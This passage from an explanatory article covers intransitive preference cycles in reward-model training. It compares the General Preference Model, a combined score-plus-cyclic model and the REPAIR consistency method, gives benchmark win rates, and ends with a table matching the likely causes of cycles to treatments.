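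Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the models produced in this way approaches the solution over many rounds. Their experiments ran for only three rounds and tested each round's model separately, so we can't use the theorem to judge how close those models came. Even the exact solution would leave some users with a response they like less than another one in the cycle. If the cycle came from pooling people with different rankings, it would be better to find out which ranking each user has.

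In May 2026, Huang and colleagues pointed out a weakness of the General Preference Model. Suppose three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them, as the deanship beats Mr. S.'s three jobs. When the model places responses on a circle, one response beats another only if the second lies within the half circle ahead of it. Three responses in a cycle never fit into one half circle, so no position on the circle lets the fourth beat all three. Adding dimensions helps, but for any fixed number of dimensions, there are some cycles for which the model can't represent a response that beats every member.

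Their solution is to add the two kinds of model together:

strength of x over y = r(x) − r(y) + cyclic part.

The combined model can give a high score r to a response that beats everything else, whatever the cyclic part looks like. On artificial data with exactly this structure, it learned faster and ended up more accurate than the General Preference Model.

Huang and colleagues also changed the training to emphasise the scores at first and bring in the cyclic part gradually. In round t, they multiply the scores by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The last row of the table gives win rates with this schedule on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, using a preference model based on Gemma 2B.

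| Test | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Combined model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| Arena-Hard after three rounds | 40.9% | 42.1% | 46.8% |

The gains on RewardBench 2 are small. The gain on Arena-Hard is bigger, but it is hard to attribute to cycles because the schedule multiplies the cyclic part by 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. We also can't use the fitted cyclic part to measure how cyclic people's judgments are. It is purely cyclic only if the numbers describing the responses average to zero. Huang and colleagues found that they didn't, so the fitted part probably included some of the ranking.

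### Training for consistency

The opposite approach is to remove the cycles before training, as Liu and colleagues do with a method called REPAIR. It scores each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It then ranks the items by score and replaces the original comparisons with those the ranking implies.

They tested it on people's judgments of summaries, after reversing 10% of the judgments at random to imitate noise. Training Llama 3 8B on the noisy judgments raised the share of five-summary sets that it judged without a cycle from 81% to 92%, and training on the repaired judgments raised it to 95%. But the model agreed with people about 70% of the time after either kind of training, so the extra consistency didn't make it better at predicting human judgments.

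Andrews proposes a method that needs no human judgments. A developer would ask a model to spend various budgets at various prices, and penalise it more the further the budgets would have to shrink before its choices stopped contradicting each other. The model would also be penalised for making contradictory choices when the same problem is worded differently. Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible goals.

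The trained model could also be consistent in the wrong way. Reversing any one of Mr. S.'s three answers removes his cycle, so a developer who penalizes cycles can't be sure that training will change only the mistaken one.

Training for consistency can also hide disagreement. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer short summaries to medium ones and medium ones to long ones, and the other 40 prefer the reverse. REPAIR would rank them short, medium, long, and the repaired data would omit the preferences of the other 40. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, most of the conflicts were errors they had introduced, so removing them was reasonable. With real data, a developer should first check whether the conflicting answers come from different people, and whether each person gives the same answers when asked again.

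### Which treatment fits which cause?

| Likely cause | Typical sign | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slips | The cycle rarely comes back when the researcher asks again | Report the ranking that reverses the fewest answers, with an estimate of the error rate |
| No preference about some pair | The agent says so when allowed, or its answer depends on position | Record the missing preference and report a partial ranking |
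| An option that changed between comparisons | The agent prefers one version of it to the other | Describe the versions separately and ask again |
| A change of mind | Early answers fit one ranking and later answers fit another | Use the later ranking and record when the agent gave it |
| Several rankings in one agent | Most rounds are transitive, but the ranking varies | Report each ranking and how often the agent uses it, and look for what makes it switch |
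| Several people's answers pooled | Each person's own answers are transitive | Report the groups separately before training on an average |
| Small differences ignored | The agent changes an answer when it sees all the steps together | Let it revise, then test the revision on new options |
| A settled cyclic preference | The same cycle returns every time, and the agent stands by it | Report a strength for each pair, and ask what the agent would take from the full list |
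| Unknown | The tests disagree, or there is too little data | Report only the comparisons that don't depend on the cycle |
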